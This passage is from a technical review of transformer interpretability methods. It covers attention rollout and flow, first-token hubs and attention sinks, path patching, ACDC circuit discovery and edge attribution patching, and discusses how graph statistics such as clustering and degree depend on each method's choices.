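- "sat": $\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac49 \approx 0.44$

Flow uses the minimum of the edge weights along each path instead of their product. Three paths lead from "sat" to "The", and each can carry 1/6, so the flow is 0.5. The flows to "cat" and "sat" are 0.33 and 0.67. The three flows add up to 1.5 because the algorithm solves a separate maximum-flow problem for each input token.

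### Do the weights track influence?

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural. They measured each token's importance by replacing it with a placeholder and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. Over 2,000 test sentences, the final layer's raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these scores, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. When they measured importance with gradients instead, the correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. The gains were smaller in DistilBERT, a pretrained model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, where the final-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14.

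None of these models had a causal mask, so every token could attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a model with a mask, rollout and flow would both be biased towards the initial tokens, and they advised normalizing for how much of the text each position can attend to. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that they had compared their methods only with raw attention and had never used a benchmark whose relevance labels were independent of the network being tested. It left flow out of its own experiments because flow was too slow.

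Rollout has performed poorly on causal language models. In one comparison in *Noiser* (2025), its faithfulness scores averaged −0.03 over six models, while three gradient-based methods and SHAP, which estimates each input's contribution to a prediction, averaged between 0.48 and 0.59. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that rollout was very similar across language models (median $r^2$ of 0.86) but explained at most 2% of the variance in how much each input affected the output. These results could well arise because rollout depends mostly on token position, as the mathematics below would predict.

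Some later methods therefore weight attention by gradients before combining it across layers. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, sets negative gradients to zero, then averages the heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies across layers. The resulting edges depend on the particular prediction, but computing them requires gradients as well as a forward pass, which makes the method closer to the gradient methods.

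### Clustering of zero, or of one

The layered token graph has edges only between neighbouring layers, so it has no triangles and its clustering coefficient is zero for every model and every text. The same is true of a head graph with this restriction.

Degree is also uninformative unless one applies a threshold. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every permitted edge exists. In a text of $n$ tokens, the node for position $j$ in a middle layer receives edges from $j$ positions in the layer below and sends edges to $n-j+1$ positions in the layer above, so its total degree is $n+1$ for every $j$.

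Rollout removes the intermediate layers and leaves one node per token, with an edge from every token to every later one. If edge direction is ignored, this graph is complete, so its clustering coefficient is 1, the maximum. The same attention weights give the minimum coefficient, 0, in the graph that keeps the intermediate layers, and neither value depends on what the model learned.

A threshold makes the rollout graph sparser, but the result depends heavily on the threshold chosen. As layers are added, the rows of $R$ become more alike, so each token sends nearly the same weight to every position. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured this in transformers without a causal mask that predict a person's age from 72 blood measurements and similar variables, with one token per variable. Their coefficient is half the largest total difference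 between any two rows, so it is zero when all rows are identical. It fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0008 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while prediction accuracy hardly changed.

Most of that fall seems to come from the method. If attention were uniform, the coefficient would be exactly $2^{-L}$, which is 0.125 for 3 layers and 0.0005 for 11. Training does affect how the weight is distributed across tokens, since the shared row was about eight times as far from uniform in trained models as in random ones. But the rollout rankings from different training runs had rank correlations of only about 0.65 to 0.80.

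When the rows match, a threshold keeps or drops all of a token's outgoing edges together. With 100 tokens, a threshold that keeps only the strongest token's edges produces a star, which has 2% density and a clustering coefficient of zero. Lowering the threshold to include a second token's edges raises the density to 4% and the clustering coefficient to 0.98, because nearly every token then has two neighbours, and those two are connected to each other. A clustering value for a thresholded rollout graph is therefore hard to interpret without the values at nearby densities.

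### Why the first token becomes a hub

In a causal model the first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. Every other token passes some weight to earlier tokens at each layer. The table shows the weights for "sat" in the "The cat sat" example at greater depths.

| Layers | Rollout: The / cat / sat | Flow: The / cat / sat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 / 0.17 / 0.67 | 0.17 / 0.17 / 0.67 |
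| 2 | 0.32 / 0.24 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.33 / 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.56 / 0.24 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.94 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.83 / 0.67 |

"The" becomes the hub by outgoing strength although no position gives it extra weight. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this for attention without a residual connection. If the weights are bounded, the cumulative attention of every position converges to the first token exponentially fast as layers are added. They call this token a "center node", a node with a directed path to every other node. If the model lets all positions attend to a block of several initial tokens, cumulative attention converges to that block instead.

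Flow shows the same bias but never collapses, because with the identity weighted at one half, the flow from a position to its own input token is at least 0.5, and no flow can exceed 1. Ranking hubs by strength might therefore give the same top hub under rollout and flow, but very different estimates of how dominant it is.

The size of the effect in rollout depends on the assumption that attention and the residual connection matter equally. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replace the fixed half with a weight $\lambda$ measured in each layer:

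$$\lambda = \frac{\|X_{\text{after}}\| + \|\text{update}\| - \|X_{\text{before}}\|}{2\,\|X_{\text{after}}\|},$$

where $X$ is the residual stream and the update is what attention adds to it. If the stream has norm 10 and the update has norm 1 and is perpendicular to it, $\lambda$ is about 0.05. Using 0.05 in all 12 layers of the example gives "The" a weight of 0.19 instead of 0.94.

They tested this on ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, comparing the last position's rollout with a gradient-based measure of each input token's influence on the output. They measured the distance between the two profiles as how far, on average, the weight would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, this distance averaged 0.62 without a residual connection, 0.60 with the fixed half and 0.09 with measured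 weights. This is strong evidence that the overwhelming first-token hub in standard rollout is mostly an artefact, at least as a description of influence on the output.

A smaller bias remains after the correction. The measured profiles are often U-shaped, with most influence at the beginning and end of the text. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives this shape from uniform causal attention with a residual connection, the same model as in the three-token example. The formula matched gradients in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with a rank correlation of 0.99. After training on real text, the U-shape remained, with sharp spikes on top of it. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the spikes fell at the joins. For a study of learned hubs, the spikes are more interesting than the first token, and the uniform-attention formula can serve as a baseline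 to subtract.

### Attention sinks

Trained models also attend heavily to the first token within single layers, a pattern known as an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token in a typical prompt. The share of heads that give this token at least 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one.

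Wu and colleagues connect sinks to their center nodes, and the position of the sink fits that account. In models that generate text or images by gradually removing noise and do not read strictly from left to right, sinks appear at positions other than the first. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the first position was the strongest sink less than 0.1% of the time in the image model SD3. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes sinks that move between positions in diffusion language models.

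But the mask cannot explain the strength of the sink. Under uniform causal attention in a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token would receive an average of 0.75% of each position's attention. Barbero and colleagues trained small models from scratch and found no sinks at the start of training, and almost none at the end if the training texts were only 128 tokens long. So a first-token hub in raw attention is largely learned, while rollout would produce one even without any learning.

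Rollout compounds the two effects. If averaged attention gave the first token 0.8 in every layer, standard rollout would assign it about 99.8% of the weight after 12 layers. The other tokens would share the remaining 0.2%, so their weights would barely differ.

A sink also may not be a hub in the usual sense of a node that spreads information. In a head that Barbero and colleagues examined in Gemma 7B, the first token had the smallest value vector, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream. When they changed one word in a prompt, the change spread further through the model if they had removed the first token. The sink seems to limit mixing between tokens, but it can still be essential. In a small model trained with a fixed start token, deleting that token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

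Architectural changes can weaken the sink without removing it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes adding a learnable sink outside the text, which absorbed much of the attention in some heads while the first token remained dominant in others. A weaker sink also doesn't imply evenly spread attention. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a softmax model with gated attention had a weaker sink than the other softmax model but relied more heavily on the end of its context.

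### From token hubs to head hubs

The hubs in all these graphs are tokens, so they can't be compared with the hubs of a weight-based head graph until the two graphs have the same nodes. Abnar and Zuidema offer a partial solution, which is to multiply a single head's attention by the averaged rollout of the layers below. This gives each head a profile over the input tokens. Two heads with similar profiles draw on the same tokens, but neither necessarily influences the other.

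Another idea is to score each head by how much the rollout changes when one removes it. The constructions that follow are proposals made here, not published methods. Let $U$ be the product of the matrices above the head's layer, $D$ the product of those below, and $H$ the number of heads per layer. The result depends on what replaces the missing head:

| Replacement for head $h$ | Change in rollout | What scores highly |
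|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $-\,U A_h D / (2H)$ | Every head scores the same |
| The average of the layer's other heads | $U(\bar A - A_h)D / (2(H-1))$ | Heads unlike the rest of their layer |
| Attention to each position's own token | $U(I - A_h)D / (2H)$ | Heads that move weight between positions, including sinks |

The scores in the top row are tied because each row of $U A_h D$ sums to one, so deleting any of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small removes exactly 1/24 of each position's weight, whatever the head does. The other two replacements do distinguish between heads, but they can give sink heads different scores. In a layer where most heads are sinks, a typical sink head scores near zero when its attention is replaced with the layer's average, and high when it is replaced with each token's attention to itself.

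Edges between heads also have equal weights. The total weight that passes through an earlier head and then a later one is $1/(2H)^2$, or 1/576 in GPT-2 small, for every permitted pair. These edges form the full head graph, whose clustering of 0.92 comes from the architecture. One can break the tie by counting only the weight that starts at a chosen token, such as "Mary" in the Mary-and-John prompt, and ends at the final position. The edges then depend on the prompt and the chosen token.

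A head graph built from rollout treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it misses everything that passes through the Q and K channels, including the link from previous-token heads to induction heads. Its edges correspond at best to the V channel, and only roughly, because rollout leaves out the value vectors.

Researchers could instead compare summaries that don't require matching nodes, such as the share of total strength held by the top tenth of nodes. These might show that strength is concentrated in both graphs, but not whether it is concentrated in the same parts of the model.

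### Graph statistics across 151 models

In the largest study of attention-graph topology, *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a separate graph for each of 62,480 attention heads in 151 language, vision and multimodal models, without chaining layers. The nodes are token positions, 50 for language and 197 for vision. To make the graphs independent of any text, they multiplied each head's query and key weights by the model's position embeddings alone. They then rescaled the weights, averaged the two directions of each edge, and computed the clustering coefficient, modularity, standard deviation of node degrees, average path length and global efficiency.

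They compared these five-number profiles with those of seven human brain networks. Language models were comparatively brain-like, with 53% to 89% of their heads, depending on the category, in the most brain-like of four clusters. Fine-tuning made little difference. Similarity to the real brain networks was higher than similarity to randomized versions, including ones that preserved degree. The paper stresses that two networks can match on all five statistics and still compute entirely different things.

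The correlations between the statistics matter more for topology. Across all heads, clustering, efficiency and path length were strongly correlated (absolute rank correlations above 0.7), while modularity and degree spread had weaker correlations (below 0.5). So if two edge definitions agree on clustering, agreement on path length adds little further evidence. The paper's main text doesn't give average clustering or degree spread for any model, so these results can't serve as reference values for other attention graphs.

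Several choices also limit what the statistics can show about causal language models. Chen and colleagues' formula for the attention graph has no causal mask, so it gives weight to edges from later tokens to earlier ones, which a causal language model cannot use. They then average the two directions, which removes the difference between sending and receiving. Many recent models have no separate position embeddings, so for these they borrowed embeddings from GPT-2 or a vision model. When they substituted shuffled or random embeddings in two Qwen models, the brain-similarity profiles stayed much the same, which they take as evidence that the learned weights determine the topology. The profiles could also have stayed similar because five summary statistics are too coarse to show the difference.

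Attention graphs from real text can carry more specific information. In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) averaged attention across the heads in each layer, ignored direction, and computed statistics from the graph's eigenvalues and the token vectors. These statistics distinguished valid from invalid mathematical proofs with 83% to 86% accuracy across seven models. Most of the valid proofs came from humans and the invalid ones from models, so differences in style could have contributed to this accuracy, but deleting steps or swapping lemmas in human proofs also shifted the statistics. The most informative statistic was different in Mistral-7B, the only model whose tokens attend to a limited window of preceding text.

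## Edges measured by intervention: path patching and edge removal

Path patching and edge removal directly test whether a connection affects the output, which composition scores and attention weights cannot do. They measure each edge for one task and one altered prompt, and the result depends on which other parts of the model the researchers hold fixed.

### Path patching, step by step

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace how GPT-2 small completes the Mary-and-John sentence. They compared a clean run on the original prompt with a corrupted run on a prompt with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the corrupted prompt lacks the information that determines the answer. They scored the output by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

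Take the edge from inhibition head 7.3 to the queries of head 9.9, which copies a name to the output. Measuring it takes three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the output of 7.3 with its corrupted value. Freeze all the other heads at their clean outputs, recompute the MLPs, and record the query that 9.9 now computes.
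3. Run the clean prompt a third time with only that query inserted into 9.9. Recompute everything downstream and measure the logit difference.

In the notation of *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, the edge's weight is $M(x \mid e = e_{x'}) - M(x)$, where $M$ is the score, $x$ is the clean prompt and $x'$ is the corrupted one. The freezing in step 2 isolates the edge. Without it, 7.3 could also affect 9.9 through a head in layer 8, and the weight would combine the effects of both routes.

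Because step 2 recomputes the MLPs, the edge also includes any influence that passes through an MLP on the way. Most automated methods instead make each MLP a node, which changes the topology. If five heads write to an MLP and five later heads read from it, recomputing the MLP can give 25 edges between heads and no hub, while making it a node gives 10 edges that all meet at the MLP.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first found the heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on, ending with a circuit of 26 heads in seven roles. Their diagram connects groups of heads by role rather than individual heads, so it has no degree distribution to compare with those of other graphs.

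*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) generalizes the method. It rewrites the network as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of each component it passes through. The chosen paths receive the corrupted input, and all the others receive the clean one. An edge corresponds to the set of all paths that run through it, but the method can also test a single long path, such as the one from the embedding through heads 4.11 and 5.5 to the output.

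### Removing edges one after another

Path patching tests each edge in a model that is otherwise intact. ACDC, the automated method of Conmy and colleagues, removes edges cumulatively. It starts with the full graph and works back from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the signal from the corrupted run and checks how far the model's output probabilities move from the original ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $D(C)$ is the divergence when only the edges in $C$ carry clean signals, ACDC removes edge $e$ when

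$$D(C \setminus \{e\}) - D(C) < \tau .$$

ACDC never restores an edge, so each test runs on a model with more corrupted signals than the one before. The threshold $\tau$ limits the damage from each removal but not the total. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a final divergence of 0.285 for a circuit in the language model Pythia-410m, over 1,000 times the threshold used.

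The methods differ most clearly when two edges carry the same information to the output. The table shows which edges each test would find if either edge alone were enough for the right answer, and which it would find if both were necessary.

| Test | Either edge is enough | Both edges are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt one edge in the clean run | Neither | Both |
| Restore one edge in the corrupted run | Both | Neither |
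| ACDC | Whichever it tests second | Both |

When either of two edges is enough on its own, ACDC removes the first one it tests because the second still works, and then keeps the second. Redundant parts can therefore have two edges, one or none, depending on the test used.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how much ACDC's circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small depend on the arbitrary order in which it visits the heads within a layer. They changed only that order and kept the threshold fixed. The circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges, about half that number, appeared in every circuit.

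### Effects on degree and clustering

An edge gets a weight of zero if it carries the same signal in the original and corrupted runs, however much the model relies on it. The corrupted Mary-and-John prompt still calls for a name, so edges that lead the model to produce a name rather than some other word can be missing from the graph. A different corrupted prompt could restore them.

The replacement signal also affects how many edges ACDC keeps. When Chen and colleagues replaced the signals on removed edges with zeros rather than corrupted signals, ACDC kept 2,195 edges on average at the same threshold, or 6.8% of the total compared with 1.1%. A sixfold change in density would alter clustering even if the edges were placed at random.

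An ACDC graph should also have few heads with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. Once ACDC has removed all of a head's outgoing edges, nothing the head receives can affect the output, so ACDC removes its incoming edges too. In a composition graph, however, a head can be a hub by in-degree even if nothing it writes affects the output.

Backup heads lower the measured degree of the heads they replace. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three main heads that copy the name in the Mary-and-John task, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because other late-layer heads took over. Chen and colleagues connect this to the hydra effect, in which a later component compensates for the loss of an important head or layer.

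How much the backup heads mask an edge's effect depends on the edge. If only the direct edge from 9.9 to the output is corrupted, later heads still read 9.9's clean output, so they don't compensate. Corrupting an edge into 9.9 changes its output for every later component, and the backups can respond. Suppose this corruption would lower the logit difference by 2, but the backups restore 1.8. The edge then has a measured weight of 0.2 and may fall below the threshold. Head 9.9 would lose incoming edges but keep its edge to the output. The backups would have few edges, because they do little while 9.9 works.

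ACDC usually makes one decision per edge for the whole prompt, which can hide edges that help at one position and hurt at another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* used gradients to estimate the size of this problem. In GPT-2 small, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges changed when opposite effects at different positions could cancel, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of prompts changed. ACDC also outputs an unweighted list of kept edges, so one can compute degree and clustering from it but not strength.

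### Seventy-five circuits from one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on a task that should always require the same computation. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model must produce the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with random ones. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control, with three independent samples for each. They tested five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The whole project took about 736 hours of GPU time.

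The overlap of two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. For circuits from the same band, it averaged 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. At 0.39, two circuits of equal size share about 56% of their edges. This is far above the overlap of about 0.01 expected for random sets of the same size, but two runs still disagree on a large share of the edges. The overlap between circuits from different bands was only 0.013 to 0.032 lower.

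The differences had little effect on performance. A circuit found on one sample worked almost equally well on another sample from the same band, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. On average, a circuit's accuracy was only two or three percentage points higher on its own band than on the others. Transfer was weaker from common words to rarer ones. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on common words scored 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common ones. Part of this gap comes from the difficulty of rarer words, since even the circuits found on them scored only 80% to 86% on their own bands.

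The paper also reports that edges specific to one band help the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they help their own. That figure is harder to interpret because the reported gain in every model equals the whole gap between the edges common to all bands and the full circuit, so the added edges may have included some that several bands share. In the four larger models, edges present in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of this gap, which is better evidence for a common mechanism.

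In a control experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on the first token. In six models where separate tests had confirmed that the two rules used different parts, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the result more convincing because it shows that the method can detect separate mechanisms, at least in models built to have them.

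Whether an evaluation tests a circuit's edges depends on which edges carry clean signals. Edge-level evaluation sends clean signals only through the selected edges, while source-level evaluation sends them through every outgoing edge of a selected component, including those that ACDC removed. For the edges common to all conditions in Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level. A high source-level score supports the choice of components, but it can't support a claim about their out-degree, because the test restores all their outgoing edges.

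### Different circuits for the Mary-and-John task

The Pythia circuits differ by accident, but Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that differ as much as possible. They used DiscoGP, which learns an on/off switch for each edge by gradient descent and sets everything outside the circuit to zero, and added a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. In GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits that both solved the Mary-and-John task perfectly but shared only 96 edges.

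| Method | What changed between runs | Average edges | Average accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP with penalty | Reuse of edges discouraged | 1,224 | 100% | 4.1% for the pair |
| DiscoGP without penalty | Random seed | 987 | 99.95% | 18.5% for one pair |
| ACDC, corrupted signals | Order of heads | 353 | 90.8% | 29% across all runs |
| ACDC, zeros | Order of heads | 2,195 | 87.5% | 4% across all runs |
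| Edge Pruning, match the full output | Random seed | 499 | 97.0% | 34% for the lowest pair |
| Edge Pruning, match the answer only | Random seed | 320 | 98.7% | 6.4% for the lowest pair |

Edge Pruning also learns switches for edges, but it replaces the signals on removed edges with corrupted or average ones. The overlaps are not directly comparable, because the overlap across many runs cannot exceed the lowest overlap between any two of them. The two Edge Pruning rows can be compared, and they show that training for the right name alone constrains the choice of edges much less than training to match the probabilities of every word. Circuits from EAP, the gradient method, also changed when only the names in the prompts were changed.

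As Chen and colleagues note, the 4.1% edge overlap is close to chance, though random sets of these sizes would overlap by only about 1.9%. The components overlapped much more, at 64%, but each circuit used around 70% of all components, so random choices would overlap by about 54%. Low edge overlap alongside high node overlap is therefore weak evidence that the circuits share their important heads.

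Chen and colleagues' results clearly show that more than one circuit can solve the same task. Their conclusion that several such circuits are active during the model's normal operation is less certain. When they removed circuit A and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 93% of circuit B's edges were still in place. If B worked independently in the full model, one would expect it to keep the answer correct. Either the 96 edges that A and B share are essential to both circuits, or B works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

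The smallest circuit they found raises the same doubt. Its three edges lead from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from the head to the output. This circuit reaches 86.7% accuracy, yet 10.7 is one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues found lowering the correct name's score. With no input to its queries or keys, the head probably attends evenly to all earlier words and lowers a name's score each time the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. If so, this circuit solves the task by counting names, and the head's role in it differs from its role in the intact model.

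In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A graph based on single removals would therefore give all three edges almost no weight.

### Stable statistics on unstable edges

The overall shape of the graph might stay the same even if half the edges change from run to run. Bayat Makou and colleagues computed graph statistics for all 75 circuits, which allows a partial test of this. They use random sets of edges only to test performance and give no statistics for randomized graphs, so the "random" columns below are rough estimates for graphs with the same number of nodes and edges, with the edges placed without regard to layers or degree.

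| Model | Density | Clustering | Random clustering | Path length | Random path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.150 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.079 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.041 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 2.02 | 2.04 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.065 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 2.12 | 1.99 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.036 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 2.22 | 2.18 |

The density counts both directions between each pair of nodes as possible edges, but a transformer allows only one, so the share of linked pairs is twice the density. Clustering and path length ignore direction.

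Path length is almost exactly what size and density predict, so it adds no information about the models. Clustering is 2 to 8 times the random value. A few very well-connected nodes could produce much of it, though many researchers would read such a high value as a sign of a small world. In Pythia-1.4b, about 160 of the roughly 250 nodes in a typical circuit write directly to the output node, and any two of them that share an edge form a triangle with it. A null model that preserves degree and layer order would show how much clustering remains after accounting for such nodes.

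Model identity explains 93% of the variation in density, 68% in clustering and 64% in diameter (the longest of the shortest paths), and the frequency band has no significant effect on any of them. However, the researchers chose a separate threshold for each model, so these percentages may partly reflect how heavily they pruned each one. In Pythia-410m, moving one step up or down in their list of thresholds changes the circuit from 3,444 edges to 2,073 or 5,949. Clustering may also depend on the threshold. It is about 0.7 in the three models whose circuits have an average KL divergence of 0.25 to 0.32, and about 0.55 in the two where the divergence is above 0.5. With only five models, one can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of pruning.

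Within a model, clustering seems steadier than the edges. If the 68% is an ordinary share of variance, the clustering values of circuits from the same model typically differ from their average by about 0.05. For Pythia-1.4b, that would be less than a tenth of the clustering value, even though the circuits share little more than half of their edges. The data therefore support the idea that aggregate statistics can stay similar across new samples of prompts, but they don't support it for a new threshold or replacement signal, since either can change density severalfold.

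Some aggregates also differ between circuits for the same task. In the pair of Mary-and-John circuits with the least overlap, Chen and colleagues found clearly different numbers of edges entering the middle-layer MLPs. This pair is a deliberately extreme case, but it shows that equally accurate circuits can distribute degree differently across layers. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' two circuits for completing Python documentation had similar layer profiles despite an overlap of only 11%.

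Stability also depends on the type of edge. In Pythia-1.4b, Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the overlap between same-band circuits is 0.74 for edges into the output, 0.46 for MLP edges and 0.32 for attention edges. A graph restricted to attention heads, like the one Wang built from composition scores, would contain only the least reproducible type of edge.

The evidence about hubs is indirect. All 25 heads in Pythia-1.4b with an induction attention pattern belong to the core that every condition shares, whereas heads that attend mainly to the first token are underrepresented there. Important heads therefore seem to recur more reliably than their individual connections. Neither paper ranks heads by degree, so it is unknown whether the same heads would be hubs in each extraction. The code and data for the 75 Pythia circuits are public, and counting each head's edges in every circuit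 would answer the question for this task.

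## Edges estimated from one or a few passes: attribution patching and its relatives

Path patching needs at least one new forward pass for every edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Neel Nanda proposed it in 2023, and *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used it to score and select the edges of a graph, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP).

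### From a patch to a gradient

Take an edge from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$. Let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the sender's outputs on the clean prompt $x$ and the corrupted prompt $x'$, and $M$ the score for the task. A first-order Taylor expansion treats $M$ as a straight line around the clean run, which gives

$$M(x \mid \text{edge patched}) - M(x) \;\approx\; (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M(x).$$

Here $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the input of $v$. The right-hand side is the EAP score of the edge.

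One backward pass is enough because the input of $v$ is the sum of the vectors its senders wrote. A small change to any of those vectors changes the sum by the same amount, so all edges into $v$ share one gradient. The two forward passes supply the differences $z'_u - z_u$, and each edge then needs only a dot product. The subtraction goes position by position, so both prompts must have the same number of tokens. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that normally drops pairs of unequal length.

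Suppose the sender writes (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient at the receiver is (0.5, 0.2). The change is (−2, 1), so the score is −1 + 0.2 = −0.8. EAP predicts that patching this edge would lower the logit difference by 0.8.

### When the gradient is zero

Now suppose the receiver uses only the first number, $t$, and that $M = 3\min(t, 1)$. On the clean prompt $t$ is 2 and $M$ is 3, while on the corrupted prompt both are 0. Patching the edge therefore lowers $M$ by 3. But $M$ is flat around $t = 2$, so the gradient is zero and so is the EAP score. A head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token can cause the same problem, because small changes to its attention scores barely change the softmax output.

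The choice of metric can make EAP give every edge a weight of zero. This happens with the KL divergence from the clean output, which Conmy and colleagues recommend for ACDC. The divergence is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so every gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using task-specific metrics.

EAP-IG, which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced in 2024, averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts' token embeddings:

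$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

If $t$ moves in proportion to the blend, five steps sample the gradient in the flat example at $t$ = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 3 at the first two points and zero at the others, so the average is 1.2 and the score is −2.4, against a true effect of −3. More steps would bring the score closer to −3, but in practice the faithfulness of the resulting circuits barely changed beyond three steps.

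EAP-IG also measures something slightly different from the effect of patching a single edge. Suppose two edges carry signals $x_1$ and $x_2$, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and $M = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$. Patching either edge alone leaves $M$ at 1 because the other signal is still 1. EAP-IG lowers both signals together, so with many steps it gives each edge a score of −0.5. An EAP-IG graph can therefore include edges of redundant heads that would be missing from a graph built from perfectly measured single-edge patches.

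"EAP-IG" refers to more than one rule. In their formula, Seth and colleagues apply the blending at the receiver's input instead of at the token embeddings. They also include EAP-GP, which replaces the straight line with a path that follows the model's gradients and takes about twice as much compute. Ten of the 13 methods in their library belong to the EAP family, so calling edges "EAP-style" does not fully specify them.

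### Strong senders and strong receivers

At one token position, the EAP score factors into three parts:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \|z'_u - z_u\| \cdot \|\nabla_v M\| \cdot \cos\theta .$$

In the first numerical example, these are about 2.24, 0.54 and −0.66. The size of the sender's change is the same for every edge leaving $u$, and the size of the gradient is the same for every edge entering $v$. Only the alignment, $\cos\theta$, depends on both $u$ and $v$.

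If the sender's change and the receiver's gradient pointed in unrelated directions, the absolute value of $\cos\theta$ would average about 0.029 in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. The typical size of each edge would then be proportional to a sender's number times a receiver's number. With three of each, the products might look like this:

| | Receiver gradient 0.5 | Receiver gradient 0.2 | Receiver gradient 0.1 |
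|---|---|---|---|
| Sender change 8 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Sender change 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Sender change 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The three strongest edges score 4.0, 1.6 and 1.0, and each touches the largest sender or the largest receiver. A graph that keeps only these edges has hubs even though no pair has any special connection. A component that changes a lot and has a large gradient would also link to others like it, which could produce clustering and a rich club. Normalized composition scores divide out the size of each head's weights. EAP has no such step, so a hub may just be a component whose output differs a lot between the two prompts.

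As with path patching, an edge that carries the same signal on both prompts gets a weight of zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* corrupts the Mary-and-John prompt by changing only the second "John", so every edge at earlier positions has zero weight.

Adding up signed scores has a less obvious consequence. The gradient at a sender's output is the sum of the gradients at everything that reads it, so

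$$\sum_v \text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_{z_u} M ,$$

which is the estimated effect of patching the sender's whole output. Likewise, the scores entering a receiver add up to the estimated effect of patching its whole input. In the full graph, signed strength therefore says nothing about wiring that a list of component scores wouldn't.

With many steps of EAP-IG, the embedding's outgoing scores add up to the full difference in the metric between the clean and corrupted prompts. On the Mary-and-John task, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports a logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so the embedding's signed outgoing strength would be −3.77, as it would for any other model with those two values.

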